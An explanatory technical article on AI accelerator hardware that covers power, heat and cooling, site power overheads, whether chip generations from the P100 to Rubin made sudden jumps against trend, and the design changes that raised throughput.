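# Sudden jumps in AI computing hardware: throughput, power draw and the limits of cooling

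## How are computing speed, electric power and heat connected?

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for matrix arithmetic, the multiplications and additions that train a neural network and produce its answers. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed to draw images on a screen. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another family. Makers bring out a new generation every year or two, and it usually calculates faster and draws more electricity than the last. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the owner has to move from the chip to the outdoor air. A jump in computing speed therefore requires more power and cooling, unless the chip's efficiency rises just as fast.

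A die is one piece of silicon. A package is the unit mounted on a circuit board, and it may hold several dies along with stacks of memory. Buyers usually count one package as one chip. A server contains several packages and some ordinary processors (CPUs) that direct them. Servers sit in a rack, a cabinet about the size of a fridge, and a data centre is a building full of racks. Nvidia, the largest maker of accelerators, now sells whole racks as single machines. Its GB200 NVL72 links 72 GPUs so tightly that they work as one.

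The product names make it easy to miscount chips. A GB200 is a module with two B200 GPUs, so an NVL72 contains 36 GB200s but 72 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research group's database of data centres, says that when people in the industry refer to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 B200s.

Nvidia's chip generations are the P100 (2016), V100 (2017), A100 (2020), H100 (2022), Blackwell (the B200 in 2024 and the B300 in 2025) and Rubin (2026). Each chip has a thermal design power (TDP), the sustained power in watts that its cooling must be able to remove. *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), an industry chart from the bank MUFG, lists a TDP of 300 W for the P100 and 700 W for the H100.

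### Operations per second and operations per joule

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition or multiplication of non-integer numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs each second. A chip's FLOP/s depends on the number format, which is how many bits represent each number. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so more operations fit on the same silicon. Epoch AI lists the H100 at about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit format and about twice that in 8-bit. The 16-bit rate is about 15 times the chip's rate for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, though part of that gain comes from circuits that Nvidia dedicated to matrix multiplication.

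Nvidia normally advertises speeds "with sparsity", a mode that skips zeros in the data, and these are double what most work can use. Quoted speeds are also peaks. Epoch AI estimates, from a survey of chips up to 2023, that training runs achieve between 20% and 70% of the peak.

Speed and power are linked by an identity:

FLOP/s = watts × (FLOP/s per watt)

The second factor is energy efficiency. A watt is one joule per second, so FLOP/s per watt is the same as operations per joule. An H100 at 990 trillion FLOP/s and 700 W performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. Throughput equals power times efficiency by definition, so it can double only if the chip draws twice the power, performs twice as many operations per joule, or combines changes in both, such as 1.25 times the power and 1.6 times the efficiency.

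### Why the power turns into heat

Nearly all the electrical energy a chip uses leaves it as heat, because the chip does no mechanical work and sends out only a little energy as signals along wires and fibres. *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, therefore treats the power a computer consumes and the heat it must shed as one quantity.

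Most of this heat comes from switching. A circuit registers a one by charging a tiny capacitance, that of the wires and transistors it feeds, up to the supply voltage, and a zero by draining it. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V takes CV² joules from the supply. Half becomes heat on the way in, and the other half when the charge drains away. Counting every such event in a second gives the switching power:

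P = αCV²f

P is the power in watts, C the total capacitance of the chip's circuits in farads, V the supply voltage in volts, and f the clock frequency in cycles per second. The activity factor α is the average share of the capacitance that the chip charges in one cycle. Circuits that hold their value add almost nothing to P, though every transistor also leaks some current while it is nominally off.

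Voltage has the largest effect on switching power because power is proportional to the square of voltage. Lowering voltage by 10% cuts switching power by 19%. Transistors also switch faster at a higher voltage, so a faster clock generally requires a higher voltage, and power then rises more steeply than throughput.

The two factors in the identity are therefore not independent. The same chip is more efficient when it runs below its maximum power. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta planned a site for GB200 GPUs, each of which can draw up to 1,200 W. In its simulations of large training runs, lowering that limit to 1,000 W reduced performance by about 5% and power by 16.7%, so the same chip did roughly 14% more work per joule. The switching formula accounts for only part of this gain, because some phases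 of training wait on memory or on the network, and extra power does not speed those up.

### Dennard scaling and its end

For about three decades, designers benefited from the switching formula by shrinking transistors. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) described the method, now called Dennard scaling. Engineers divide every dimension and voltage by a factor κ, and multiply by κ the concentration of the impurity atoms that make silicon conduct. The electric fields inside the transistor stay the same, so it behaves like the larger one. The team built transistors at κ = 5 and found that, once rescaled, their current and voltage curves closely matched those of the originals.

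κ was typically 1.4 from one manufacturing generation to the next. The middle column below follows the recipe, and the right-hand column applies the same formula to a shrink in which the voltage stays the same.

| Quantity after one step (κ = 1.4) | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits per unit area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Capacitance per circuit | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
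| Supply voltage | × 0.7 | × 1 |
| Power per circuit | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2 |

Under the recipe, a designer got twice as many circuits, each 1.4 times as fast, from the same area and power. Operations per joule rose by κ³, or about 2.7 times, and the heat leaving each square centimetre did not rise. In practice, though, power per area crept upward even while scaling was working well, because supply voltages stayed at 5 V through the late 1980s and early 1990s, and designers later raised clock speeds faster than shrinking alone allowed.

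The 1974 paper already contains the reason the recipe would eventually fail. A transistor counts as off when its gate voltage is below a certain threshold, but some current still leaks through it. This leakage falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, at a rate that depends on temperature but not on the transistor's size. At room temperature, cutting the leakage tenfold takes a drop of at least 60 millivolts. A lower supply voltage requires a lower threshold, and each reduction in the threshold multiplies the leakage. Eventually the leakage became too high for designers to go further, and the industry moved from the middle column of the table towards the right-hand one.

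For decades, smaller transistors needed less voltage, which kept a chip's heat per square centimetre roughly constant. The end of this trend, known as Dennard scaling, is usually dated to the mid-2000s, when the clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped climbing steadily. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) dates it slightly later, with a marked slowdown from 2007 and almost nothing left by 2012. Heat then became a limit on design, because with the voltage stuck, a chip that used all its new transistors at ever higher clock speeds would have doubled its heat per square centimetre with each generation. Makers held clock speeds roughly steady and used the extra transistors to add more processors working in parallel, which suits the matrix arithmetic of AI well.

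The National Research Council's committee gave 130 W as the physical limit for cooling a microprocessor with air, and said that even approaching it took massive heat sinks. Accelerators now run at many times that power, but they need more cooling equipment to do so. Ardestani and colleagues state that a GB200, at 1,200 W, needs liquid cooling.

### From chip power to site power

Less than half of the power an AI data centre consumes goes to the chips themselves (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). Ardestani and colleagues itemise the power use of one rack, which gives an idea of where the rest goes. Its 36 GPUs, which Meta planned to hold at 960 W each, take 34.6 kW. The switch chips that connect them take 9.4 kW, and the CPUs with their memory take 3.6 kW. Converting the incoming alternating current to direct current loses another 2.2 kW. Meta budgets 49.2 kW for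 the whole rack, assuming that the parts never all peak at once, and the GPUs account for about 70% of that. The network between racks takes 8% to 9% of the site's power, and storage and supporting servers use power too.

All of this power goes to IT equipment, and cooling requires more. The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power used by the whole facility divided by the power used by its IT equipment, normally averaged over a year. A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the notes to its database of GPU clusters, cites American averages for 2023 of 1.14 for specialised AI facilities and 1.43 for data centres overall. Google reached 1.09 across its sites in 2025.

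An annual average PUE understates the power a grid connection must carry on a hot afternoon, when cooling uses the most power. Meta's engineers reserved 300 kW of every 3 MW switchboard for cooling and other mechanical equipment, and found that summer demand exceeded their planning estimates for short periods. For this reason, Epoch AI uses peak PUE, meaning PUE at full load. Its default assumptions are 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

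PUE doesn't measure how power is divided within the IT equipment. A site with a PUE of 1.1 may still use half its IT power on things other than accelerators. Epoch AI estimates a whole site's power by multiplying the power of its chips by three ratios: 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for IT equipment outside the servers, and 1.4 for peak PUE. The product is 2.44, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5. It uses this figure to estimate that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. In that breakdown, the GPUs account for 41% of the site's power, the rest of the servers for 22%, other IT equipment for 9%, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses for about 29%.

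At 700 W each, 10,000 H100s draw 7 MW, and with the multiplier of 2.5 the site needs 17.5 MW. However, Epoch AI derived its ratios from GB200 machines, so this result should be checked against figures for the H100 itself. Epoch AI's notes on GPU clusters give an overhead of 1.82 for H100 servers, before PUE. Meta's planners estimated that 150 MW of IT capacity would support 108,000 H100s, or 1.39 kW per chip.

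| Basis | Calculation | Site power for 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's rounded multiplier | 7 MW × 2.5 | 17.5 MW |
| H100 server overhead, peak PUE of 1.4 | 7 MW × 1.82 × 1.4 | 17.8 MW |
| Meta's planning figure, peak PUE of 1.2 | 13.9 MW × 1.2 | 16.7 MW |
| H100 server overhead, average PUE of AI sites | 7 MW × 1.82 × 1.14 | 14.5 MW |

So 17.5 MW is a fair estimate of the power connection such a site needs, but probably too high for its average consumption, especially since chips do not always reach their TDP, which is a maximum. The multiplier is also too high where an operator limits its chips' power. In Meta's plan, GB200 GPUs running at their full 1,200 W would have needed 1.69 times their TDP in IT power, close to the 1.74 implied by Epoch AI's first two ratios. Capped at 960 W, they needed only 1.45 times TDP.

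Meta chose the cap because the site's power was fixed but the number of chips could vary. With the watts in the identity held constant, only greater efficiency across the whole site can raise throughput. The same 150 MW could support 86,000 GB200 GPUs at 960 W each instead of 108,000 H100s. Each GB200 does 2.4 times the work of an H100 on 1.37 times the power, or 1.75 times the work per watt of chip power. The planners calculated 1.9 times the throughput for the whole cluster, because the power drawn by the equipment around each chip had grown proportionally less than the chip's own.

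## What counts as a sudden jump, and have AI chips made one?

Almost every new accelerator is faster than the one before it, so only progress well ahead of the earlier trend counts as a sudden jump. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term prospects of AI, measures this gap in years. The researchers calculated how long it would have taken to reach a new result at the past rate of progress, then subtracted the time that had actually passed.

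By this measure, AI chips have made one clear jump. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits built for matrix multiplication, and 16-bit arithmetic speeds moved about four and a half years ahead of trend. That is less than half of the ten years AI Impacts used as its lower threshold.

The sum is easy when progress is linear. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A machine that now reaches 800 has added 200 units, which is 100 years of progress in five years, so it came 95 years early. Chips improve by a roughly constant percentage instead, and the equivalent formula is:

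years early = log(new speed ÷ old speed) ÷ log(1 + annual growth rate) − years elapsed

The two logarithms convert a ratio of speeds into the number of years that steady growth would need to produce it.

AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It called a jump robust if the past trend was regular enough for the new point to fall clearly outside it. The researchers studied 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, including ship sizes, bridge spans and the ratings of chess programs. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a century. Only ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century.

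These counts overstate how often technology jumps, because the researchers looked for cases that seemed discontinuous. AI Impacts describes the results as a loose upper bound on the frequency of jumps in similar trends. However, the study may have missed some jumps because it covered only part of the history of some trends. Even in a sample selected for likely jumps, about 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps.

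For chips, as for older technologies, the answer can also depend on which trend the researcher draws through the old data and, just as much, on the metric. The steamship *Great Eastern* came about 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early on a curve that was already steepening. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear sign of progress in energy per dollar.

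### Five steps from the P100 to the B300

Epoch AI finds that the 16-bit speed of machine-learning hardware has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Nvidia's P100, released in April 2016, had a peak 16-bit speed of 21 trillion FLOP/s. The V100, released in June 2017, reached 120 trillion, nearly six times as much. At 36% a year, that gain would have taken 5.7 years. It took 1.2 years, so the V100 was about 4.5 years ahead of the trend.

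In 32-bit arithmetic, the same step raised speed from 11 trillion to 16 trillion FLOP/s, or about 1.5 times, in line with growth of 36% a year over 1.2 years. The V100 was also only 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor in 16-bit arithmetic when it used its ordinary circuits. The rest of the 16-bit gain came from new matrix circuits, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, so there would have been no jump in 2017 for programs that did no matrix arithmetic.

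The figure of 4.5 years overstates how early the V100 was in one respect. Epoch AI fitted the 36% rate to the whole period, including chips released long after 2017. A strict test would use only data from before the V100, but that is impossible in 16-bit because Epoch AI's 16-bit figures begin with the P100. In the 32-bit figures, which go back further, the speed of the fastest chip in the table rose from 0.62 trillion FLOP/s in June 2008 to 11 trillion with the P100, or about 45% a year. At that rate, the V100 was 3.5 years early.

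Google's TPU v2 came out between the P100 and the V100. Epoch AI dates it to May 2017, seven weeks before the V100, and it reached 45 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit format. If we count the next chip from any maker as the P100's successor, the 4.5 years split into about 1.4 for the TPU v2 and 3 for the V100.

Later generations have kept closer to the trend:

| Step | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Gain | Years of progress at 36% a year | Years elapsed | Years early |
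|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 | 21 to 120 | × 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| V100 to A100 | 120 to 310 | × 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| A100 to H100 | 310 to 990 | × 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| H100 to B200 | 990 to 2,200 | × 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| B200 to B300 | 2,200 to 2,500 | × 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | −1.0 |

The H100 and the B200 each look about a year early against the 36% trend, partly because Epoch AI treats the gains from tensor cores as an addition to that trend. Every chip in the table from the V100 onwards has tensor cores. Speeds with them grew by about 45% a year between the V100 and the B300, and against that rate the H100 was 0.8 years early and the B200 about 0.6. The B200 also looks earlier because Epoch AI dates it to March 2024, although its sales series has no B200s until the last quarter of that year. Counting from then cuts the chip's lead over the 36% trend to about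 half a year.

None of these steps comes near AI Impacts' thresholds, which are set in years and so are very demanding for a field that improves this fast. At 36% growth a year, a chip released two years after its predecessor would need 12 years of growth at once, a gain of 40 times, to be ten years ahead of the trend. A century of growth at that rate multiplies speed by more than 20 trillion. AI Impacts also found no ten-year jump in telecommunications bandwidth between 1840 and 2015. A buyer may care more about how many times faster a chip is than the trend predicted. The V100 fails the ten-year test, but it was about four times as fast as predicted for its release date, a large surprise for anyone planning a computing budget.

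### Per chip, per watt, per dollar or per rack

Peak speed per chip is only one way to compare generations, and it favours chips that are simply bigger, hotter or more expensive. Epoch AI's sales database makes it possible to check the alternatives. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. An A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100, and a B200 or a B300 as about 2.5. Epoch AI also lists a TDP for each chip (400 W for the A100, 700 W for the H100, 1,200 W for the B200 and 1,400 W for the B300) and an approximate price ($12,000, $25,000, $37,000 and $43,000). Dividing one by the other gives these gains from each generation to the next:

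| 8-bit speed | A100 to H100 | H100 to B200 | B200 to B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per chip | × 3.2 | × 2.5 | × 1.0 |
| Per watt of TDP | × 1.8 | × 1.5 | × 0.86 |
| Per dollar | × 1.5 | × 1.7 | × 0.86 |

Efficiency did not jump between these chips. Based on Epoch AI's release dates, speed per watt improved by 29% a year from the A100 to the H100 and by 30% a year from the H100 to the B200. More than a third of the H100's per-chip speed advantage over the A100, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from drawing more power. The H100 was therefore a much smaller improvement for operators with a fixed grid connection than its speed per chip suggested.

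The B300 looks like a step backwards when judged by 8-bit speed, which leaves out memory and shorter number formats that buyers also pay for. Epoch AI has built an index of how well hardware runs finished models (inference) that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year. Capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times.

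Price also narrows the gains over longer periods. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price, in 2025 dollars, for roughly 200 times the performance, making it about 37 times as cost-effective. The average purchase offers less performance per dollar than best-value chips such as Google's TPU v6e, because most spending goes to Nvidia, whose margins are relatively high.

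Counting by the rack makes the jump look larger instead. If an operator replaces a rack of 32 H100s, in four servers of eight, with an NVL72 machine, the new rack has the capacity of about 182 H100s, or 5.7 times as much. The faster chip accounts for a factor of 2.5, and fitting 72 chips where there used to be 32 accounts for the other 2.25. The chips' combined TDP rises from 22 kW to 86 kW. That is a large jump for an engineer who has to cool the rack, although comparing the same two generations per watt shows hardly any jump.

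### The world's total capacity

A record-breaking chip matters little until it is made in large numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the figures above, estimates how many accelerators Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei deliver each quarter, mostly from revenue, prices and company disclosures. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity sold per quarter grew about sixfold during 2023, led by Nvidia's H100, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months.

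Epoch AI earlier estimated growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It fitted a single trend to both the surge and the slower growth that followed, so extrapolating from 3.3 in effect assumes that part of the 2023 surge will happen again.

Sixfold growth amounts to about two years of progress at the more recent rate, so the world total was roughly one year ahead of that rate in 2023. This is not a strict test either, because the series starts in 2022 and leaves no earlier trend to compare with.

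Nvidia's quarterly sales, measured in H100-equivalents, grew 5.8-fold between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023. Most of that growth came from selling more chips, as the number sold grew 2.7-fold, from about 174,000 to 466,000. The rest came from the H100 replacing the A100, which made the average chip 2.2 times as fast.

When Nvidia introduced Blackwell, by contrast, the total capacity of the chips it sold grew mainly because the chips were faster. Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, 1.03 million against 1.07 million, but their combined capacity was 2.9 times as high. Part of the rise in average speed came from the disappearance of the H20, a slow chip for the Chinese market that had made up a quarter of the chips sold a year earlier. Excluding the H20, the number of chips rose by 28% and the average chip became 2.3 times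 as fast.

Google's TPUs are a more recent example. Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this was 65% more than in the second quarter, and that their combined computing capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents as Google moved to more powerful models. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 21% faster than in the previous quarter. Broadcom began production shipments of a new model, the TPU 8i, in its third fiscal quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Broadcom's chief executive claims that the 8i at least matches Nvidia's Rubin. A chip that powerful would have raised the average by far more if it had replaced the older models all at once.

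### Why the total rises smoothly

Total capacity is a stock, and each quarter's sales are a flow into it. A better chip changes the flow first, and only as fast as it displaces the old chip on the production line. Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents, and makers ship a million chips every quarter, each worth one H100. A chip 2.5 times as fast then comes out and takes over shipments in four equal steps. Capacities are in millions of H100-equivalents:

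| Quarter | New chip's share of shipments | Capacity shipped | Total capacity | Total if the new chip had never come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 25% | 1.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.8 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 75% | 2.1 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 100% | 2.5 | 17.8 | 14.0 |

After a year, the best chip and the average chip leaving the factory are both 2.5 times as fast as before. Total capacity grows faster without ever jumping, and is only 27% higher than it would have been otherwise.

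Actual launches have followed this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 and its Chinese version, the H800, made up 3% of the AI chips Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2022, 42% two quarters later and 95% by the end of 2023. The B200, about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, first appears in the estimates in the last quarter of 2024. Its arrival is hard to see in Nvidia's cumulative sales since 2022, measured in H100-equivalents, which grew by 32% in the quarter before it appeared, 36% in each of the next two quarters, and then 30% and 29%.

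New chips replace old ones rather than adding to them partly because supply is limited. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2026 that demand still exceeded the company's supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. By then Nvidia had committed to buying $390 billion of goods and services from its suppliers, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mainly because of long-term memory contracts. A new design cannot quickly raise the number of chips when factories and memory makers are already working at their limit.

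Smooth growth can still be fast. If capacity grows 2.5 times a year, 60% of all the capacity ever sold is less than a year old. By the end of September 2025, four quarters after the first recorded B200 sales, Blackwell chips accounted for more than half of the capacity Nvidia had sold since 2022. The delay between a jump in the best chip and a comparable change in the world's stock is therefore about a year or two. It would be far longer in an industry that grew 10% a year.

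The published series is probably smoother than reality. Nvidia's fiscal quarters do not match the calendar, so Epoch AI converts the figures by assuming that sales ran at a constant rate within each period. Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia does not consistently break its revenue down by chip, so it partly infers the speed of each changeover from company commentary. The estimates count chips delivered rather than chips in use, and they ignore retirements, which matter little while the stock is growing so fast.

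Exact totals call for more caution than growth rates. Most of Epoch AI's confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the estimated number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was later cut from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. A separate revision had changed the estimated number of TPUs by only about 5% but raised their estimated capacity by 36%, because Google appeared to have switched to new generations faster than Epoch AI had assumed. Small differences in the timing of such a switch can evidently change the total considerably.

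Nvidia has begun its next changeover, to the Rubin generation. In October 2026 Epoch AI saw some evidence that growth in quarterly sales was slowing further, though it was not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggested that the slowdown might reflect a lull between generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales up to the end of its July quarter. Nvidia recorded its first Rubin sales in the following quarter, which ended on 25 October. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for that quarter, and nearly $20 billion of the company's revenue came from the Vera Rubin platform, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia described this as the fastest launch in its history. Epoch AI estimates that the B200 brought in about $7.4 billion in its first quarter, but the comparison is loose because Vera Rubin systems also contain Nvidia's own CPUs.

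Even so, Rubin's revenue was less than a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter, so most of what the company sold was still older hardware. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers brought Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell systems took. If that pace holds for other buyers, the lag between delivery and use will smooth this changeover less than it did the last one.

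## Which design changes raise a chip's throughput?

Designers have made AI chips faster mainly by having them compute with fewer bits per number and by adding circuits that multiply whole matrices. Both methods have already produced most of the speed gains they can. Finer transistors, larger packages and faster memory can still raise throughput, but those gains come more slowly or cost more.

A single Nvidia chip's peak speed at running neural networks rose about a thousandfold in ten years, from the K20X of 2012 to the H100. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke down that gain in a talk at the 2023 Hot Chips conference. The first two columns below are his, and the third previews the rest of this section.

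| Source of the gain | Factor | Can designers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits to 8 | × 16 | Once or twice more |
| Instructions that each do more arithmetic | × 12.5 | Hardly at all |
| Finer manufacturing, from "28 nm" to "5 nm" | × 2.5 | Yes, but slowly |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | × 2 | Mostly on paper |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows account for more than three-quarters of the total gain and finer manufacturing for about 13%. The thousandfold figure is a generous estimate because it compares 32-bit operations with 8-bit ones and assumes that half the numbers in the network are zeros. Without the last row, the gain would be 500-fold.

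### Matrix units

Before a processor can multiply two numbers, it must fetch and decode an instruction and read the numbers from registers, which are small memories beside the arithmetic circuits. According to Dally's figures, this overhead uses about 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic when an instruction performs only one 16-bit multiplication and addition.

A matrix unit, or tensor core, spreads the overhead of one instruction across many multiplications. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications but only 32 input numbers, because each number is used four times. Using a separate instruction for each multiplication would mean reading 128 numbers and incurring the overhead 64 times. Dally put the overhead of a tensor-core instruction at about 22% of the energy of its arithmetic.

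Total energy per operation therefore fell from about 21 times the energy of the arithmetic itself to 1.22 times, a 17-fold improvement. Removing all the remaining overhead would reduce it by only another factor of 1.22, which is why the V100's jump was a one-off. Later tensor cores do more work per clock cycle because they contain more multipliers, which take up more silicon.

### Shorter numbers

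A binary multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. Two eight-digit numbers require 64 single-digit products and two four-digit numbers require 16, so the multiplier's area and energy scale roughly with the square of the number of digits. A floating-point circuit multiplies only the significant digits this way and adds the exponents. The usual 16-bit format has 11 significant binary digits and requires 121 one-bit products, the most common 8-bit format has four and requires 16, and the 4-bit format has two and requires 4.

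Halving the number of bits in each value usually only doubles throughput, because throughput depends on more than the multipliers. Registers and wires carry a limited number of bits per cycle, and the chip still adds up the products in a longer format to keep rounding errors from accumulating. Designers can get a larger gain by giving more silicon to the shortest format. The B300 performs 1.5 times as many 4-bit operations per second as the B200, although its 8-bit speed is about the same.

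Four bits can represent only 16 codes. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, these stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. NVFP4 covers a wider range by giving every block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which raises storage to 4.5 bits per number. A second scale factor applies to the whole matrix.

A 2-bit format would have four codes, and the same scale factors would take up a fifth of its storage. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would reach the minimum of one bit. If each doubled throughput, as earlier halvings usually did, designers could gain at most another factor of four, and only if networks worked at one bit.

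### Experiments in 4-bit training

Storing numbers in fewer bits does less harm to a trained network than to one still in training. Training adjusts each weight, one of the network's stored numbers, by many tiny amounts, and coarse rounding can erase those adjustments or push them all in the same direction.

Nvidia tested its 4-bit format on a large scale in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Its researchers used the format to train a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write), and trained a comparison model in an 8-bit format. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%. The 4-bit model did somewhat worse on programming.

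To achieve this, the team had to keep about 15% of the network's main layers in 16-bit. They also had to round gradients (the numbers that determine how training changes each weight) up or down at random, so that errors would cancel on average, and mix the numbers in some matrices before rounding, to spread out extreme values that would otherwise dominate a block's scale factor. If the 16-bit layers do 15% of the arithmetic and everything else runs four times as fast, the whole calculation runs only 2.8 times as fast.

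The 4-bit model's training error stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run, but the gap widened to about 1.5% towards the end. *FP4 All the Way* (Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this happens because gradients shrink as a network approaches its final state, while rounding noise does not. The researchers found that 4-bit training becomes less effective once the gradient is smaller than about √3 times the noise. They trained a 4-bit model with 7 billion weights to roughly the same quality as a 16-bit one, but they used Intel chips that have no 4-bit circuits, so the experiment tested accuracy, not speed.

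In 2026 *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues) described a rounding method with less than half the error of ordinary random rounding, in tests on models of up to 1.9 billion weights. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion weights released that March, in NVFP4. That is good evidence that NVFP4 works for a long commercial training run, but it doesn't show how good the same model would have been if trained in 8-bit.

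In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar, Ankner and colleagues estimated that about 7 or 8 bits is best for a fixed compute budget, based on a formula fitted to 465 small training runs. With fewer bits, a developer needs a larger model to reach the same quality, and eventually the extra size cancels the saving. Block scaling and better rounding have probably lowered that optimum since, but the trade-off remains, and no one has yet trained a large, competitive model entirely in 2-bit arithmetic.

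### Zeros, transistors and silicon

Multiplying by zero is wasted work, and many weights in a trained network are so close to zero that setting them to zero does little harm. Nvidia's chips since the A100 can skip half the multiplications if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Trained networks don't normally follow this pattern, so developers have to impose it and then retrain the network to recover the lost accuracy. Few do, so the doubled speeds Nvidia advertises rarely apply. Many current models save more computation with a mixture of experts design, which uses only a fraction of the weights for each token and needs no special circuits.

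Finer manufacturing fits more transistors into the same area, which gives a modest but repeatable gain. The A100 has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres, and the H100 has 80 billion on 814, or about 1.5 times as many per unit area. Neither die could have been much bigger, because the machines that print circuits onto silicon expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time.

Nvidia got around that limit with Blackwell by joining two dies in one package. The B200's 16-bit speed is 2.2 times the H100's, and most of that gain comes from the second die. A maker can keep adding dies as long as it can connect, power and cool them. But twice the silicon costs about twice as much to make and, at the same clock speed and voltage, draws about twice the power.

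### How the H100 beat the A100

Nvidia's specifications for the two chips show how several design changes together raise throughput. Each chip is divided into cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors, and each core contains four tensor cores.

| 16-bit arithmetic, without sparsity | A100 | H100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores in use | 108 | 132 | × 1.22 |
| FLOP per core per clock cycle | 2,048 | 4,096 | × 2 |
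| Clock frequency (billion cycles per second) | 1.41 | 1.83 | × 1.30 |
| Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 312 | 989 | × 3.2 |

The H100 has 2.4 times as many multipliers as the A100 but only 1.5 times as many transistors, so its designers must have given multiplication a larger share of the die. Designers can keep increasing that share only until the multipliers leave too little room for the memory and wiring that supply them with data. The H100 also has a faster clock, which raised its power draw as well as its speed.

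The H100 also introduced 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which runs at twice the chip's 16-bit rate. Moving from 16-bit training on A100s to 8-bit training on H100s raised peak speed by a factor of 6.3. The A100 could already process 8-bit whole numbers at twice its 16-bit rate, so the gain between the two chips' 8-bit rates is a factor of 3.2.

### Rubin's published speed

Nvidia lists a Rubin GPU at 35,000 trillion FLOP/s for training and 50,000 trillion for inference, both in its 4-bit format. The corresponding Blackwell figure is 10,000 trillion for either use. Nvidia attributes the higher inference speed to "adaptive compression", a hardware feature that Blackwell lacks, so 35,000 trillion is the safer figure to compare with older chips.

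These speeds are per package. Rubin and Blackwell packages each hold two compute dies, so none of the 3.5-fold gain in training speed comes from adding a die. The transistor count rose 1.6-fold, from 208 billion in Blackwell to 336 billion in Rubin. The rest of the gain must come from a faster clock or from devoting more of the chip to short formats. Nvidia's figure for 64-bit arithmetic outside the tensor cores, which scientific simulations use, fell from 40 trillion to 33 trillion FLOP/s.

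Rubin's lead is similar in 8-bit computation. In March 2025, Nvidia announced a training speed of 1.2 million trillion 8-bit FLOP/s for the Rubin rack. That is equivalent to between eight and nine H100s per package, compared with about 2.5 for a B200.

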